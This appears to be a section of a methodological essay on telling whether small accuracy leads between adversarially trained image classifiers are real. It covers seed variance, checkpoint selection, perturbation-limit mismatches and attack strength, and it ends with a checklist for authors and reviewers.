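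Three runs are generally too few to show that a small difference is real. In *Adaptive Observation Control for Active Visual Recognition* (2026), which does not study attacks, two versions of an image classifier differed by 0.1 points over three seeds, and the 95% interval for the difference ran from −0.62 to 0.82. For the adversarially trained networks above, a lead of roughly 0.3 to 0.5 points would be significant with five runs per method, depending on which standard deviation is more accurate.

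*On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (Le and Cao, 2026) reports much larger variation between seeds. Across ten small MNIST networks that differed only in their seeds, the standard deviation was 0.057 points for ordinary accuracy and 28.9 points for the share of images that a verifier could certify. The paper also lists 11 others that claim improvements in certified robustness of at most 9.85 points without giving confidence intervals.

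The 28.9 figure shouldn't be applied to adversarial accuracy on CIFAR-10. Le and Cao's networks had ordinary training, and they checked only 100 images for each. The spread was also widest at a perturbation limit where the certified share fell from 81.6% just below the limit to 22.3% just above it. Near that limit, a slight difference in how much perturbation each network tolerates changes the share greatly. Their request for confidence intervals is still sound.

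Le and Cao also describe a 2023 result by Jordan on ordinary accuracy. Seeds that did better on one set of test images did almost no better on a second set, with a correlation of 3.1%. Much of the variation between reruns may therefore be sampling error, with each network happening to suit some of the test images. If this holds for adversarial accuracy too, adding the error from reruns to the sampling error counts part of the uncertainty twice, which only makes the evaluator a little too cautious.

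### Checkpoints and perturbation limits

Adversarial accuracy on test images often peaks during training and then declines, a problem called robust overfitting. The choice of checkpoint, the saved version of the network being compared, can therefore matter more than the choice of defence. In Wu and colleagues' results, standard training had 48.81% accuracy under AutoAttack at its best checkpoint and 43.19% at its final one, while ADR had 50.38% and 47.18%. ADR leads by 1.57 points at the best checkpoints and by 3.99 at the final ones. Carelessly comparing ADR's best checkpoint with standard training's final one would have given a lead of 7.19 points.

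The effect was even larger for Tack and colleagues. On the small network, adding consistency to standard training raised accuracy under AutoAttack by 8.14 points at the end of training, but by only 1.42 points between the best checkpoints. Both numbers are correct, though the larger one mostly measures protection against overfitting, which early stopping also provides.

Picking the checkpoint that scores best on the test images biases the reported score upwards. Suppose ten checkpoints are equally good and their scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 0.2 points. The highest of the ten scores will on average be about 0.3 points too high. Picking the checkpoint on a separate validation set avoids this. If both defences' checkpoints are picked on the test images in the same way, the bias largely cancels, but developers who tried many versions of a new method usually had more chances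 to get a high score by luck than they had with the baseline.

Reporting the best of several training runs works the same way. Wu and colleagues' main results appear to come from the first of their five runs, since the accuracies on unaltered images match. That run had the highest PGD accuracy of the five for both methods, 0.20 points above the mean for standard training and 0.22 for ADR, so the two excesses nearly cancel when the methods are compared. A paper that compared its best run with a rival's average would add about 0.2 points to its apparent advantage.

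A defence can also gain a small lead from being tested at a smaller perturbation limit, such as 0.031 instead of 8/255, which is about 0.1 units larger on the 0–255 scale. Under PGD, Tack and colleagues' standard adversarially trained network had 65.93% accuracy at a limit of 4, 44.86% at 8 and 19.23% at 16. Its accuracy therefore falls by 3.2 to 5.3 points per unit near 8, or about 0.3 to 0.5 points for a difference of 0.1 units. Results for the TRADES network fit this estimate, though the attack settings also differed. Its accuracy under MT was 53.07% at 0.031 in Gowal and colleagues' test and 52.61% at 8/255 in Ma and colleagues'.

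On RobustBench, the defence in 35th place has 59.64% adversarial accuracy at a perturbation limit of 0.031, and the one in 36th has 59.53% at 8/255 (about 0.0314). The smaller limit probably raises the first defence's accuracy by several times its 0.11-point lead, so the order would probably reverse if both faced the same limit.

### Verdicts on leads of 0.3, 1 and 4 points

If two defences, each represented by one trained network, have about 50% adversarial accuracy on all 10,000 test images at 8/255, use the same rule for choosing the checkpoint, and disagree on 950 images, the choice of images contributes a standard error of 0.31 points to the difference between them. Variation in training contributes between 0.22 and 0.52 points, for a combined standard error of roughly 0.4 to 0.6. One method would need to lead by about 0.7 to 1.2 points for chance alone to be an unlikely explanation.

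Slack adds to this, and there is no formula for its size. The verdicts below are judgements based on how much one defence's lead over another has changed in published re-tests.

| Measured lead | PGD with restarts | MT | AutoAttack plus an adaptive attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 points | No evidence of a difference | No evidence of a difference | A tie, unless the networks disagree on very few images |
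| 1 point | Undecided | Probably real for two conventionally trained networks | Probably real for these two networks, but reruns needed for the methods |
| 4 points | Likely only if the training methods are similar | Real for conventional adversarial training, open for unusual defences | Real, though the size may be off by a point |

A lead of 0.3 points is too small to show that one defence is better, whichever attack is used. If the two networks disagree on 950 images, the lead is about one standard error, counting only the uncertainty from the sample of test images. It would be significant only if they disagreed on fewer than about 220 images, and even then another training run could reverse it. In practice, it makes sense to treat the defences as equal and choose between them on other grounds, such as accuracy on unaltered images or training compute.

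Whether a 1-point lead is credible depends on the attack. The paired test gives a clearly significant result for the two networks, but a lead of this size under PGD has disappeared or reversed several times, including twice in Tack and colleagues' experiments. MT removes most of that risk for ordinary adversarial training, where it usually came within about 0.3 points of Ma and colleagues' strongest attack, so most of the lead would probably remain even if MT overestimated one network's accuracy more than the other's.

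If one defence adds a component that interferes with gradients, the comparison needs an adaptive attack as well as AutoAttack, as it did for MeanSparse's apparent gain of 1.57 points. A 1-point lead under both attacks is probably a real difference between the two networks, but it may not be due to the training method. The lead is between 1.7 and 2.6 combined standard errors, so its significance will be unclear until someone repeats the training.

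Chance explains almost none of a 4-point lead, so the only serious threat to it is slack, and under PGD that threat is still large. When MT replaced PGD, the network trained on unlabelled images lost 4.17 points of its lead over TRADES, which would have erased a 4-point lead. If the two defences differ only in a detail, such as the learning rate or the depth of the network, their slacks are more likely to be similar and the PGD lead deserves more trust.

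A 4-point lead under MT should hold for conventional adversarial training, but it can be badly misleading for defences with imbalanced gradients. The adversarial interpolation network was more than 13 points ahead of TRADES under Ma and colleagues' MT attack and is more than 16 points behind it under AutoAttack. Label smoothing or any unusual training loss is a reason to check for this problem. If a 4-point lead remains after AutoAttack and a competent adaptive attack on both defences, a reader would need a specific reason to doubt which defence is ahead, such as a part of one of the defences that neither attack dealt with.

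### What to report and what to ask for

A paper that proposes a defence should report:

- adversarial accuracy on all 10,000 test images, with the exact perturbation limit;
- scores under AutoAttack and an adaptive attack, and the share of images that survive both;
- the same attacks on the baseline, at the same compute budget;
- the outcome for every image, so that others can run the paired test;
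- the mean and standard deviation over at least five training runs of each method;
- the rule for choosing the checkpoint, and the images used to apply it.

A reviewer who sees a small lead should ask:

- how many images survive only under the new defence, and how many only under the baseline;
- whether the lead holds when the attack targets each wrong class in turn and starts with large steps;
- what happens to the lead if the new defence faces ten times as much compute;
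- whether the baseline had the same tuning, stopping rule and number of attempts;
- which part of the defence could disturb the gradients, and which attack works around it.
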